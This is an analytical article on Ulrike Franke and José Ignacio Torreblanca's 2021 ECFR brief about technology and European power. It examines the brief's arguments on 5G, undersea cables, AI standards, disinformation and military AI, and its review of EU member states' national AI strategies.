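# "Geo-tech politics": Ulrike Franke and José Ignacio Torreblanca's 2021 paper on technology and European power

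## The paper, its authors and European technology policy before July 2021

*Geo-tech politics* (2021), by Ulrike Franke and José Ignacio Torreblanca, is a policy brief on technology and international power. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think-tank, published it in July 2021 under the subtitle "Why technology shapes European power". Franke and Torreblanca argue that the European Union has treated new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), mainly as a matter of markets and rules, while other powers treat it as a source of power. They say this makes Europe dependent on foreign suppliers and standards, which other states can use to apply pressure, and leaves it open to direct interference, for example through disinformation. They want the EU and its member states to plan for the effects their technology policy has abroad and to win over partner countries. The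 fourteen-page brief relies mostly on examples. Its only systematic evidence is a review of the AI policy documents that 21 member states had published by then.

ECFR opened in October 2007 and calls itself the first pan-European think-tank. Despite its name, it is not an EU institution. In 2021 it had offices in seven capitals. A council of more than two hundred politicians, officials, thinkers and business people advises its staff. ECFR is a registered charity, and the only funder named in the brief is the Open Society Foundations, listed ahead of unnamed foundations, individuals and companies. ECFR takes no collective positions and its papers represent only their authors' views, so the claims in the brief are Franke and Torreblanca's own.

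Technology companies are among ECFR's donors. ECFR's undated list *Our funding*, online in April 2024, includes Amazon, Apple, Ericsson, Nokia and Telefónica under corporations, along with a larger number of governments and public bodies. A later list, online in March 2026, still includes Nokia and Telefónica but not the other three. Nokia and Ericsson make equipment for 5G mobile networks, one of the subjects of the brief. Both lists are too late to establish who was giving money in 2021. Franke and Torreblanca thank colleagues and two members of the ECFR council in their acknowledgements, and mention no sponsor.

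Franke wrote her Oxford doctorate on the use of drones by Western armed forces and has since written on AI in warfare and on German and European defence, according to her ECFR profile. When the brief appeared, she was leading ECFR's Technology and European Power Initiative. Torreblanca is a political scientist who teaches EU politics at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university. According to his UNED staff page, *Jose Ignacio Torreblanca Paya*, he headed ECFR's Madrid office from 2007 to 2016 and from 2018 to 2025, and was opinion editor of the newspaper *El País* for the two years in between. In 2016 he co-wrote a chapter for ECFR on the "geoeconomics" of digital technology. Both he and Franke contributed to *Europe's digital sovereignty* (2020), an essay collection that Carla Hobbs edited for ECFR.

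### Who decides what in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws for the single market, enforces competition rules and negotiates trade agreements. Foreign and defence policy stays largely with the 27 member states, whose foreign ministers meet in the Council of the EU and can usually act only if they all agree. The EU also has a high representative for foreign affairs and a diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, but neither can commit a government without its consent.

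Technology falls on both sides of this line. A mobile network is both a commercial purchase and a security risk, and a chip factory is both an investment and a strategic asset. In *Europe in the Geopolitics of Technology*, a paper for the French institute Ifri, Pannier (2021) described how the EU's "5G Toolbox" encouraged governments from January 2020 to assess the risks in their networks. An EU regulation on the screening of foreign investments was in operation from October 2020, but each national government still decided whether to accept an investment, and in early 2021 ten member states had no screening mechanism. The regulation reflected concern about Chinese investors, who had acquired the German robot-maker Kuka in 2016 and three of Sweden's most advanced semiconductor companies in 2018.

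The Commission has far more power inside the single market. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, governs how companies and public bodies may collect and use personal data. It applies to a company in California that serves customers in the EU as much as to one in Berlin. Few large companies can afford to leave the EU market, and running one set of privacy practices worldwide is often cheaper than running two, so many of them extended their European practices to other places. Legislators elsewhere, including in parts of the United States, wrote similar laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect", which is also the title of her 2020 book. Franke and Torreblanca doubt that the EU will easily repeat the GDPR's success.

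The Commission next began work on rules for AI. Andrea Renda, who sat on its High-Level Expert Group on AI, described the first steps in an essay for Hobbs's collection. The 52-member group published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019. Under the guidelines, a trustworthy system must comply with the law, respect ethical principles and be robust, which includes being safe and reliable. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper that proposed binding rules for "high-risk" uses in fields such as healthcare, transport, policing and the courts.

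The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Providers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, while most other uses would face few new obligations. Foreign firms selling into the EU would also have to comply, as with the GDPR. The draft did not cover systems built solely for military use. When Franke and Torreblanca wrote, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had yet to amend and adopt it.

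### From 5G to Munich

The dispute over 5G brought security into European technology policy. Under President Donald Trump, the US government pressed its allies to keep Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei, out of their new mobile networks, in a campaign it called the "Clean Network". In February 2020 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that intelligence cooperation could suffer if allies did not find other providers. Until then, European governments had mostly left such purchases to telecoms operators, and Chinese equipment was attractive and cheap. The choice of supplier could now affect the alliance with the United States. Franke and Torreblanca describe the episode as a wake-up call for many member states, though in their view some were still avoiding a decision in 2021.

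The United States also used export controls, which require companies to get government permission before selling certain goods to certain buyers. Washington applied them to semiconductors to cut off Chinese supply lines. Pannier reports that European governments and businesses worried about their own access to chips and software, and rejected the Trump administration's strategy of "decoupling", the separation of the American and Chinese economies. American companies were just as concerned. Europe's position was awkward because its companies depended on US providers for 90% of their data management, while 98% of the EU's imports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, came from China.

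These disputes all came up at the Munich Security Conference in February 2020, an annual meeting of political leaders, officials and defence experts. In *It's Technology, Not "Westlessness" That Matters*, Dempsey (2020) disputed the conference's theme, the fading of the West, and argued that the West would thrive only if its leaders learned to harness technology to strengthen democracy. Franke wrote about the same meeting for ECFR in *Upstaged* (2020). There were several panels and town-hall meetings on AI, 5G and the digital world, and she found the composition of the panels more revealing than the speeches. She concluded that two players were going to fight over technology and that Europe was not one of them. Franke and Torreblanca return to the conference in the opening pages of their 2021 brief, where they write that others saw the EU as "at best" a mediator between the United States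 and China.

On 19 February, within days of the conference, the Commission published the white paper on AI together with a European data strategy. These were a regulator's plans, but Franke's complaint in Munich had not been about regulation.

### The essay collection of July 2020

Hobbs's collection grew out of Europe's Digital Power, a project that ECFR launched with the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica in 2019. The team held workshops in London, Berlin and Washington, and an online one for Brussels, and consulted more than a hundred policymakers, regulators, technology companies and academics. ECFR then asked some of the participants to write essays. The collection has eight, on subjects from Chinese 5G suppliers to rural broadband, and covers Spain more than its European title suggests.

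Its summary includes the line "Referees do not win the game," which Hobbs attributes to a participant in the workshops. The EU was the referee, writing rules for digital markets in which American and Chinese companies were the players. Hobbs reports overwhelming agreement that regulation alone would not protect European interests and that the EU had to invest in infrastructure, skills and industry of its own.

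In the collection's introduction, Jeremy Shapiro, ECFR's research director, defined digital sovereignty as the ability to control new digital technologies and their effects on society. "Technological sovereignty" means nearly the same thing: a state, or the EU, can obtain and govern the technologies it needs without another power dictating the terms. Neither term requires Europe to make everything itself, and Shapiro expected the EU and its member states to remain deeply interdependent with others. The idea also grew out of the older debate on "strategic autonomy", Europe's capacity to act for itself in security and defence. Csernatoni (2021) traces the shift from strategic autonomy to technological sovereignty in *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power*, published a month after the brief.

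Franke's essay compared French, German and EU thinking on ethical AI. Torreblanca's essay, on disinformation, outlined much of what the brief later said about foreign interference. He argued that social media companies earn money by holding attention, that emotional and divisive material holds it best, and that this creates an opportunity for anyone who wants to manipulate opinion. As one example, he cited the firm Alto Analytics, which examined 25 million social media movements from the Spanish campaign for the May 2019 European elections. It found that 0.05% of users, whose behaviour suggested automation, produced at least 10% of the political content. This figure does not show whether the accounts changed anyone's vote.

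Torreblanca then extended the problem to foreign policy. Russia and China, he wrote, make the most systematic use of disinformation, because authoritarian governments have to control information at home and can use the same methods abroad. He thought the EU was well placed to lead by giving platforms a legal "duty of care", which would make them responsible for harms that arise on their services. But he acknowledged that stricter rules for Facebook and Twitter had already pushed toxic content into closed services such as WhatsApp, where it is harder to detect, and he thought giving governments the power to censor was as bad an idea as leaving it with the companies.

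In the 2020 collection, Hobbs and her contributors focused mostly on what Europe lacked at home, and two of them, Janka Oertel and Frances Burwell, saw a possible opportunity in mediating between Washington and Beijing. In their brief a year later, Franke and Torreblanca wrote that domestic questions such as connectivity, start-ups and digital skills were getting enough attention, and they treated mediation as a role the EU should outgrow.

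Telefónica published its own edition, Álvarez-Pallete López, Giddens and colleagues' *Europe's digital sovereignty*. Both editions open with a preface by José María Álvarez-Pallete López, then the company's chairman and chief executive. He called for investment in high-capacity networks, modernised competition rules and "the same rules and the same obligations for the same services". A network operator has a commercial interest in all three. ECFR disclosed the collaboration in the collection and thanked Telefónica for its support, but did not state the amount.

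### March to July 2021

On 9 March 2021 the Commission published its "digital compass", a plan for the EU's digital development up to 2030. One target was for Europe to make at least 20% of the world's microprocessors by value. As part of the plan, the Commission was also considering a fund to narrow the digital gap in partner countries, particularly in Africa, and to promote EU technology and values there. In April, Pannier judged that the EU and its member states had made notable progress at home over three years, while the foreign policy side was "only now emerging". Also in April, DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, published a study on Europe in the "global tech race", which found that the EU had fallen behind in a rivalry led by the United States and China.

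Much of the brief's diagnosis was therefore already circulating before July 2021. Franke and Torreblanca acknowledge that most European analyses already dealt with Europe's place in the competition between the United States and China. They wanted to draw attention also to third countries, which have to live with EU rules they had no part in making, and to the EU's own power.

Relations with Washington had meanwhile improved under President Joe Biden. At their summit in June 2021, the EU and the United States announced a standing forum called the Trade and Technology Council. When it was still a proposal, Pannier had suggested using it to seek common ground on the main transatlantic disputes of the time, which were over data transfers and the regulation and taxation of large platforms.

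The last event before the brief appeared was a meeting of EU foreign ministers on 12 July. Item four on the Council of the EU's *Provisional agenda* (2021), dated 9 July, was an exchange of views on the "Geopolitics of new digital technologies". The ministers also approved the Council's conclusions on connectivity, *A Globally Connected Europe* (2021), which cover transport, energy and digital links between the EU and the rest of the world. They endorsed a "geostrategic approach" that would serve the EU's security interests and its economic and development policy. Agence Europe, in *EU must develop geostrategic and global approach to connectivity, says EU Council*, quoted a speaker on Chinese influence: "There is no point in complaining. We have to offer alternatives". MERICS, in *EU connectivity initiative + Values issues + Lithuania*, read the connectivity plan as partly a response to China's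 Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad.

Franke and Torreblanca cite these conclusions as a recent sign of progress, though they attribute them to the European Council, a separate body made up of heads of state and government. The conclusions predate the brief, so it cannot have caused them. The foreign ministers had also put the brief's central subject on their agenda before it came out. This fits poorly with the picture of an EU that ignores the geopolitics of technology, but an exchange of views does not commit any government to anything, and the Council's conclusions left the spending and the projects for later.

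## The argument of July 2021: dependence and interference

Franke and Torreblanca make their general case in a few pages of introduction. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. Technology shifts power between states. It can make a country richer and so more influential abroad, and it can give its armed forces an advantage. Whoever makes a product also decides which values and standards go into it.
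2. Ownership of a technology matters little while markets are open and strong international institutions enforce the rules. A government can then rely on foreign chips or network equipment, because somebody will sell them.
3. Those conditions no longer hold. Great powers use other countries' reliance on them to apply pressure, and they are trying to set up spheres of influence.
4. A country without secure access to key technologies is therefore exposed. Others can withhold what it needs, set standards that it has to follow, or interfere directly in its affairs.
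5. The EU's market is so large that its rules, and its failure to make rules, affect other countries and the EU's own power. Its technology policy is also foreign policy, whether or not anyone in Brussels intends it.

Most of the argument depends on the third step. The evidence for it is the American campaign over 5G, US export controls on semiconductors, and the Chinese leadership's push to lead the world in AI by 2030 and rely less on global supply chains. These examples show that both powers treat technology strategically, but not how far open markets had stopped working, and the brief contains no measure of that.

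The evidence on AI in particular is mostly statements by other governments. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, mentioned China 699 times in its report and Europe 93 times. Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Such statements are good evidence that governments see AI as a source of power, but they do little to show that the governments are right. The belief may be enough for the argument, though, because a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power will act on that expectation, and this will affect Europe.

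### What Europeans overlook

Franke and Torreblanca accuse Europeans of overlooking two things: what EU decisions do to outsiders, and what they do to the EU's own power.

Outsiders often have to follow EU rules, but EU lawmaking is so complicated and inward-looking that it leaves little time to consider the effects on them. The brief gives three examples. The Common Agricultural Policy, the EU's system of farm support, began as a way to balance French and German interests and had huge effects worldwide. The association agreement with Ukraine had dramatic geopolitical consequences that EU policymakers did not fully anticipate. And EU regulators did not foresee the global impact of the GDPR.

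The examples are very different. The Ukraine agreement led to a confrontation with Russia, while the spread of the GDPR was largely a success for the EU. That spread also cannot have been a complete surprise, since the regulators wrote the law to cover foreign companies. They may not have expected so much imitation, however.

Franke and Torreblanca's complaint about power concerns how the EU sees itself. Because the EU grew up as a market run by technocrats, the Commission thinks about regulating markets and seldom asks whether a decision makes the EU stronger or weaker relative to others. They accept that one could see this as a civilisational advance, and they say they are not calling for an "adversarial, competitive stance". But they argue that other powers will compete over Europe even if Europe does not want to compete.

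### 5G and the price of independence

A state that leads in a technology, or has a monopoly on it, can withhold it or ask for a change in foreign policy in return for supplying it. Franke and Torreblanca warn that EU members could become "digital colonies". They also warn that if European suppliers fall behind, Europe's partners will buy from others and may come to depend on those suppliers.

Both China and the United States had leverage over Europe in 5G. Washington said that Huawei's equipment could be used for spying, which Huawei denied. The paper's section on 5G mostly covers American pressure on allies and doesn't explain what a Chinese supplier could do to a European network.

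Franke and Torreblanca explain that Chinese suppliers were so hard to beat because they had a protected home market. ECFR's *Home advantage*, which they link to, gives an earlier example from solar power. Chinese solar panel manufacturers devastated the German industry with very low prices, and most of their price advantage came from the scale of their protected home market, not from state support.

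Europe was nevertheless in a good position on 5G. ECIPE's *Securing Europe's Future* notes that Ericsson and Nokia are two of the world's largest suppliers of telecoms equipment. The United States had no significant competitor of its own. Franke and Torreblanca conclude that Europe could secure its independence in 5G "at a relatively low cost", but they give no figure.

Published estimates of the cost differed by a factor of about 18. In June 2019 the news agency AFP saw an internal assessment by the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, that put the cost of banning Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE at up to €55 billion ($62 billion), with delays of up to 18 months. The two companies then supplied about 40% of the EU market. Three months later the research firm Strand Consult put the cost at $3.5 billion. Virki (2019), in *Europe's China telecoms gear ban would cost industry $3.5 billion*,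 reported that Huawei backed the GSMA. The estimates also differed in scope, since Strand Consult's covered only equipment eligible for an upgrade to 5G, according to TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion*. Calling the cost "relatively low" is plausible if Strand Consult was right, but hard to defend if the GSMA was.

China could also retaliate. The Wire China reports that Ericsson had an 11% share of China's 5G roll-out in 2020, before Sweden banned Huawei, and that China later excluded both Ericsson and Nokia from a tender. Choosing a domestic supplier may therefore reduce that supplier's sales abroad. The brief does not mention this, although it may help explain why some governments were still putting off a decision. Germany did not reach even a tentative agreement on Huawei until July 2024, according to Ruhlig (2025).

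### Undersea cables

According to Franke and Torreblanca, 97% of internet traffic and $10 trillion in financial transactions a day pass through undersea cables. They link to *Undersea Cables* (Sunak 2017), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange by a member of parliament who later became prime minister. Sunak wrote of 97% of "global communications" and took both that figure and the $10 trillion from publications of 2012, so the numbers were about a decade old by 2021. "Internet traffic" is also too broad, because much of it never crosses a sea. More precisely, according to a later report from TeleGeography, a company that maps the cable network, undersea cables carry over 99% of data travelling between continents and more than $12 trillion in financial transactions a day.

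The brief covers only briefly who could misuse the cables, but *Network effects*, another ECFR paper it links to, gives more detail. Governments license the companies that land cables on their coasts, and can keep out those they distrust. They can also influence a cable's route. The US government stopped Google and Facebook from building a cable to Hong Kong because a Chinese broadband provider was involved. Even in waters where its rights are limited, a state can delay construction on a pretext such as protecting fisheries.

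Companies that manage cables can often gain access to the data they carry. Cable owners usually sell capacity to separate businesses that run cloud services or data centres, but China's Hengtong Group combined these roles in the PEACE cable, which was under construction from Pakistan to Marseille. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned that a Hengtong consortium could "manage and redirect the data flow". Hengtong's founder is a former army officer and a member of China's legislature. ECFR cites no case in which the company tapped or diverted data. Orange, a telecoms company partly owned by the French state, had helped create the opportunity to do so by agreeing to host the cable's terminal in Marseille.

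Franke and Torreblanca add that physical damage to undersea cables "could be catastrophic". Causing a catastrophe in a rich country would probably take a coordinated attack. Sunak counted more than 30 cables connecting Britain to mainland Europe and the United States, enough to reroute traffic if fishing boats damage one or two. Somalia had no such reserve, and cable damage in July 2017 left it almost without internet access for three weeks, at an estimated cost of $10 million a day, about half of its daily output. Europe's weak point was Egypt, since every undersea cable between Europe and Asia passed through it in 2021.

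The EU could do little about any of this directly, because only member states can license cables, but it could offer money. The brief's model is BELLA, a project that helped to finance a cable between Portugal and Brazil, with the Commission as lead investor. Franke and Torreblanca worried most that Chinese and American companies would come to dominate the Mediterranean. In *Troubled waters* (2026), Pearson still considered foreign ownership a bigger problem than sabotage.

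### Standards for AI and data

A technical standard is a specification that lets products from different makers work together. Once many companies have built to it, changing it is expensive, so those who write the standard have lasting influence over those who adopt it. The United States set most early digital standards, and other countries later gained a say, with European support. Franke and Torreblanca feared that the internet would split into an American and a Chinese version, forcing countries to choose one and lose access to the other market.

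They then apply the idea to AI and describe three possible outcomes:

- Nobody sets ethical standards. Courts, police forces and lenders use opaque systems that reinforce biases, and people have no means of appeal. Governments use AI to control their populations.
- Others set the standards, and the EU has to follow rules that it could not influence.
- The EU succeeds with "trustworthy AI". Europeans trust the technology and use more of it, other countries adopt similar rules, and "AI made in Europe" becomes a selling point.

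The second outcome depends on treating ethical principles as if they were technical standards. Franke and Torreblanca link to AI principles published by Google, Microsoft and a research academy in Beijing. A manufacturer that ignores a technical standard may make products that do not connect to anyone else's. A government faces no comparable consequence for ignoring Google's principles, and the EU can pass binding law for its own market regardless of them. Foreign companies would influence Europe more through the design of the systems it buys from them, which is the point about values in the first step of the argument.

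The third outcome assumes that stricter rules lead to more use of AI, but the brief offers no evidence for this. A year earlier, Matthias Bauer and Fredrik Erixon had predicted the opposite in *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*. They expected the Commission's idea of testing AI applications before they go on sale to delay useful products, burden small companies and encourage European developers to move to the United States. Neither side had data, because no such law was in force anywhere in the EU.

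On data privacy, Franke and Torreblanca warn that apps from countries with weak protections, "most often authoritarian states such as China", collect information about Europeans. Foreign companies could use it to develop AI, and foreign governments could use it for surveillance or coercion. They argue that Europeans will not be fully protected unless the rest of the world adopts rules similar to Europe's. Yet the articles they link to here include one on Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and others on commercial tracking in the United States, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond authoritarian states.

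### Disinformation and military AI

The brief describes foreign interference as a long chain of events, starting from the point in Torreblanca's 2020 essay that social media companies profit from divisive content. Foreign governments use these companies' services to spread extremism and distrust. Voters then lose faith in democracy and stop supporting human rights and alliances abroad, and authoritarian governments gain influence over international institutions. Franke and Torreblanca cite Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, as evidence of a sustained decline in democracy. This evidence does not show that foreign disinformation caused the decline, which could have many other causes.

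Their only example of AI in such an operation was wrong. They write that deepfakes, meaning video or audio that AI has generated or altered, "have already been used to trick EU politicians". The case was a series of video calls in which two Russian pranksters led politicians from several countries to believe they were talking to Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. In The Verge's *'Deepfake' that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*, one of the pranksters said that he resembled Volkov and had used only makeup, and the pair described obscure camera angles. That article appeared on 30 April 2021, according to journalism.design, more than two months before the brief. The calls were still a deception that suited the Russian government, even though they did not require AI.

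Military AI could give an opponent better logistics, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Franke and Torreblanca argue that if Europe ignored it, Europe would be vulnerable to new forms of attack and its forces would lose the ability to operate with American ones. If American commanders plan with AI systems that European units cannot connect to, for example, joint operations become slower and harder, and opponents may take more risks. This case fits awkwardly under the heading of interference, because the problem is that Europe has fallen behind an ally, which can happen without any foreign government interfering.

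The worst case in the brief is "the erosion of nuclear deterrence". Franke and Torreblanca do not explain it, but they link to a paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Deterrence requires a potential attacker to believe that enough of the other side's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. AI could undermine that belief by making hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers easier to find. This danger was hypothetical in 2021, and it would arise from progress in Russia or China whether or not European armies adopted AI. European adoption would do more to improve interoperability than to prevent this danger.

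Franke and Torreblanca also say that the EU may be able to use the tools of interference itself. That makes sense for military technology but is hard to reconcile with their defence of democracy if the tools include disinformation. In their short version for a wider audience, ECFR's *Europe needs a change in mindset on technology and geopolitics*, they limit the remark to "some of these tools" but don't say which.

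The risks from AI in the brief are therefore biased decisions, surveillance, manipulation and military weakness, all of which come from what people and governments do with AI or from careless design. They do not include loss of human control over AI. Franke and Torreblanca come closest to discussing it when they mention lethal autonomous weapons, whose most problematic uses they hope Europe can help to limit. They link to a newspaper review of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping AI under control, but apparently only as the source of the Putin quotation.

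### Where the argument pulls in different directions

Franke and Torreblanca's account of the Brussels effect is hard to reconcile with their hopes for AI. They write that the GDPR spread when technology was "still under the geopolitical radar". They argue that governments and companies now understand that rules are a form of power, so the EU cannot expect to repeat that success. But in the section on standards, they hope that European leadership on ethical AI will prompt others to follow EU regulations.

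They could answer that the EU would have to work for it this time, through diplomacy and offers to partner countries, such as their proposed "tech compact". This removes the direct contradiction but leaves the earlier complaint that outsiders have to live with rules they did not help to write. Consulting other countries would address that complaint, but a country that adopts finished EU rules in return for better market access is still following somebody else's rules.

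A second difficulty is deciding which suppliers are a threat. Franke and Torreblanca warn against dependence on foreign providers, "particularly non-democratic states". Yet in their account the United States pressed allies over 5G and restricted the sale of chips, and American companies run the social networks that carry disinformation. They see the United States mainly as a partner, and in security it was one. But they define dependence by what a supplier is able to do, and an ally can also withhold technology.

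This may be why the brief does not discuss cloud services, the rented computing and storage that American companies dominated in Europe, although Bauer and Erixon had already covered Gaia-X, a Franco-German cloud project. They had also covered European fears, which they thought exaggerated, that the US Cloud Act of 2018 gave American investigators wide access to data. The brief mentions semiconductors only as part of the American-Chinese contest or as a passing example, and does not address where Europe would get its own chips in a crisis. These are large omissions for a paper about AI and power. By late 2024, AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* put American cloud companies and Nvidia's chips at the centre of Europe's dependence in AI.

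### Two objections

Bauer and Erixon object to the idea of sovereignty itself. They wrote for ECIPE, a Brussels think-tank, with support from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade association whose member technology companies stood to lose from restrictions on foreign providers. They completed the paper in May 2020, so it criticises the wider debate rather than the brief. They argue that "technology sovereignty" can refer to European values, state control, industrial competitiveness or cybersecurity, and that politicians can use it to justify almost any measure. In practice, they say, it may mean subsidies for well-connected companies and barriers to foreign ones. They warn that trading partners would retaliate against European exports, and that smaller member states would lose access to good technology for the sake of French and German industry.

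Their evidence comes from the first months of the covid-19 pandemic, when foreign cloud, payment and communication services kept working while some domestic systems failed, including a French government tool for remote teaching. The evidence supports a fair point about quality, but it does not test the danger that concerns Franke and Torreblanca, because no foreign government was trying to cut Europe off during the pandemic.

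Franke and Torreblanca's best reply is that they do not recommend self-sufficiency. They mention concerns about protectionism and "techno-nationalism", and they want common standards with other democracies and a data agreement with the United States, much as Bauer and Erixon do. They have less of an answer to the charge of vagueness. They call technological sovereignty crucial for an independent foreign policy but never define it, and they give no test for deciding which dependencies are tolerable. A government that wanted to protect a favoured company could quote them, including their demand for reciprocity in market access from countries that restrict digital trade.

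The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, questions the idea of competition between blocs. Writing about EU industrial policy in 2024, when public investment in AI had become a priority, it argues that countries and blocs "do not compete like players on a field" and that it is rarely clear what the game is. Talk of a race obscures who in Europe benefits. Public money spent in the name of a common European interest may go to companies that already dominate the market, or to surveillance and border control. Even successful European start-ups tend to depend on the large American cloud companies as they grow.

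Franke and Torreblanca can reply that they never ask Europe to win a race. They disclaim an adversarial stance, and much of their section on AI is about protecting people from biased or oppressive systems. They can also say that Washington and Beijing will think in terms of power even if Europe refuses to. That is a reasonable defence of paying attention to power, but it leaves open whose power is at stake. They usually write as if Europe had a single interest, and as if what is good for European companies or the defence industry were good for Europeans in general. Their talk of battlegrounds and digital colonies also makes their disclaimer easy to miss.

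## How national governments differed on AI, and the evidence for it

By July 2021, 21 member states had published AI policy documents with their priorities, recommendations and funding plans. Franke and Torreblanca write that economics ministries, or less often innovation ministries, wrote or led almost all of them, and that most governments saw AI mainly in economic terms. The paper names only France among the "very few exceptions" that dealt with how AI might affect the international balance of power. Even fewer mentioned defence.

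This finding takes up one paragraph of the brief, in a section that calls for closer cooperation between the EU and its member states. Franke and Torreblanca based it on documents and did not survey governments or citizens. They provide no table, no results by country and no rules for deciding when a document counts as dealing with a subject. The brief does not specify whether "very few" means two countries or five. Most of the detail is in two longer comparisons that Franke had already published.

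### France, Germany and Italy in 2019

In December 2018 the European Commission asked member states to adopt national AI strategies by mid-2019. At least seven had done so by July 2019, when *Machine politics*, a paper by Franke and Sartori for ECFR, compared the three largest countries of the present EU.

The French government commissioned a 152-page AI strategy from a team of experts led by Cédric Villani, a member of parliament. The team included an engineer from the French defence procurement agency. They chose four sectors in which they thought French industry could compete with non-European giants: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. They quoted Putin's remark about AI and ruling the world, and warned that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects. They called lethal autonomous weapons one of the greatest concerns about AI, but argued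 that France should keep up its research because its competitors were becoming more capable. The French defence ministry had announced in early 2018 that it would invest €100 million a year in AI research.

The ministries for research, the economy and labour led the work on Germany's 47-page strategy and consulted all the other ministries. They planned at least 100 new professorships and wanted to help the *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and medium-sized companies, keep making world-leading products. The words "Europe", "European" and "EU" appear about 90 times, but Franke and Sartori found no sign that the ministries thought of AI as a source of German influence in the world. Only one sentence deals with military uses, and it leaves research on them to "departmental responsibilities", which in practice meant the defence ministry. Members of a parliamentary committee of inquiry on AI also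 noticed the gap.

Italy had no AI strategy yet. A group of experts working for the economic development ministry had finished draft proposals in May 2019, with 79 recommendations on subjects such as research, skills, data and public administration. The defence ministry wrote about AI in its own documents.

Franke and Sartori conclude that who wrote each text directly affected its tone and focus. The German defence ministry and Foreign Office were consulted but did not lead the work, and Franke and Sartori think this is probably why the German strategy lacks defence content. That explanation is plausible, but it can't be proved from two finished strategies. France has nuclear weapons and a long habit of independence in defence, so a French economics ministry might also have written about military AI. The German text is government policy, while the French one is advice to a government, and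 Franke and Sartori say the French text was more ambitious than a ministry's publication would have been.

### The study for the European Parliament

The brief's paragraph on national strategies condenses a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy* (Franke, 2021) and repeats some of it word for word. Franke wrote that study for the European Parliament's special committee on AI, and it came out in June 2021, a month before the brief.

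The strategies varied widely. Estonia's had 10 pages, and four governments published only in their national language. Many were ambitious. Czechia wanted to be a model European country for AI, and Malta wanted to be the "Ultimate AI Launchpad". Finland worried about losing researchers to other AI powers, and Luxembourg admitted that it had limited opportunities for ground-breaking research. Every strategy touched on ethics, which Denmark and Lithuania made their first priority. The Danish government added that Europe should not copy the United States or China, because both invested heavily in AI with little regard for responsibility and privacy.

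Franke found that only "a handful" of the 21 strategies discussed military AI, and she names the countries:

| Country | Military AI in the national strategy, according to Franke |
|---|---|
| France | Defence is a priority sector; the strategy covers at length how the US uses new technology in its armed forces |
| Netherlands | Specific uses, including decision support, intelligence gathering and unmanned systems for areas that troops cannot enter |
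| Hungary, Latvia, Sweden | Brief acknowledgement |
| Germany | One sentence, which leaves the subject to the defence ministry |
| Italy | Nothing, although Italy was NATO's fifth-largest defence spender |

Six governments therefore at least mentioned military AI. Franke describes only France as an outlier on the balance of power, and otherwise writes that "very few" strategies note other geopolitical challenges. Judging by the study, defence was probably a more common subject than the balance of power, though both were rare. The brief instead presents defence as the rarer of the two.

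The list also complicates the explanation that strategies left out military AI because of who wrote them. If economics and innovation ministries led almost all the strategies, they must have led some of the six that mention military AI, so their leadership evidently did not prevent a strategy from covering the subject.

Franke gives no coding method in the study either, but an annex links to the strategies so that others can check her reading. The annex lists 20 countries, not 21. The figure of 21 may count documents, since Finland has two, or she may have left out Poland by mistake, since the text mentions Polish plans for AI in agriculture.

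*AI Watch* (2021), published the same month by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counted 20 member states with published strategies and seven in the final stage of drafting. Representatives of the member states checked the data. The 20 include Poland and Slovenia, neither of which is in Franke's annex, so at least two countries in the annex had not yet published a final strategy by the Commission's count. The figure of 21 member states is therefore less exact than it looks, but the difference hardly matters for the argument, because one or two more documents would not turn a handful into a majority.

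Unlike the brief, the study also covers artificial general intelligence, AI that could match humans across most tasks. Franke discusses it as one of six ways AI might change the balance of power, and says Europe has an interest in avoiding outcomes such as a superintelligence "able to obliterate humankind".

### Why a strategy might leave out defence

A government can take military AI seriously and still leave it out of a strategy written by its economics ministry. Germany's strategy assigns the subject to another ministry, and Italy's defence ministry was already writing about it separately. France covered defence in its national strategy but also published a separate strategy on military AI in September 2019. According to Franke, the Dutch defence ministry was reportedly preparing one as well.

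The Commission's request also encouraged civilian strategies, because a ministry could answer its questions fully without mentioning the armed forces. Franke and Sartori list the main aims of the Commission's plan as investment, research, training, better public administration and ethical guidelines. The Joint Research Centre later reviewed the national strategies under five headings, from "human capital" to "infrastructure", none of which was defence.

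Governments were meanwhile paying for weapons that relied on AI. Italy, Spain and Sweden were among France's partners in nEUROn, a highly autonomous experimental combat drone. Germany and Spain had joined France in the Future Combat Air System, which would combine a piloted fighter with swarms of autonomous drones. Franke and Sartori describe two parallel discussions, a public one about arms control and one within the defence industry about how to build AI into its products. Counting mentions in national strategies captures none of the industry discussion.

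Lorenz's August 2021 policy brief, *AI Standardization and Foreign Policy*, describes European foreign policy makers as engaged in regulating AI at the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but absent from the bodies that write technical standards for it. Their absence supports Franke and Torreblanca's worry that others would set the standards. Franke and Torreblanca mention in their introduction that a few foreign ministries had begun producing strategies on the geopolitics of technology, but they do not say which ones or what the strategies contained.

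There is still a good case for the brief's reading. A national strategy brings together the plans of a government's ministries, and a subject left to one department may never influence decisions on research funding or industry. If defence ministries were thinking about military AI separately, they had published little on it. In June 2021 France was still the only EU country with a dedicated military AI strategy, and Franke and Sartori had predicted in 2019 that the German defence ministry would probably not publish one. Franke writes that officials in many countries seemed uncomfortable with the subject unless the question was whether to ban lethal autonomous weapons. She recommended that the EU encourage member states to publish military AI strategies so that they could harmonise their approaches.

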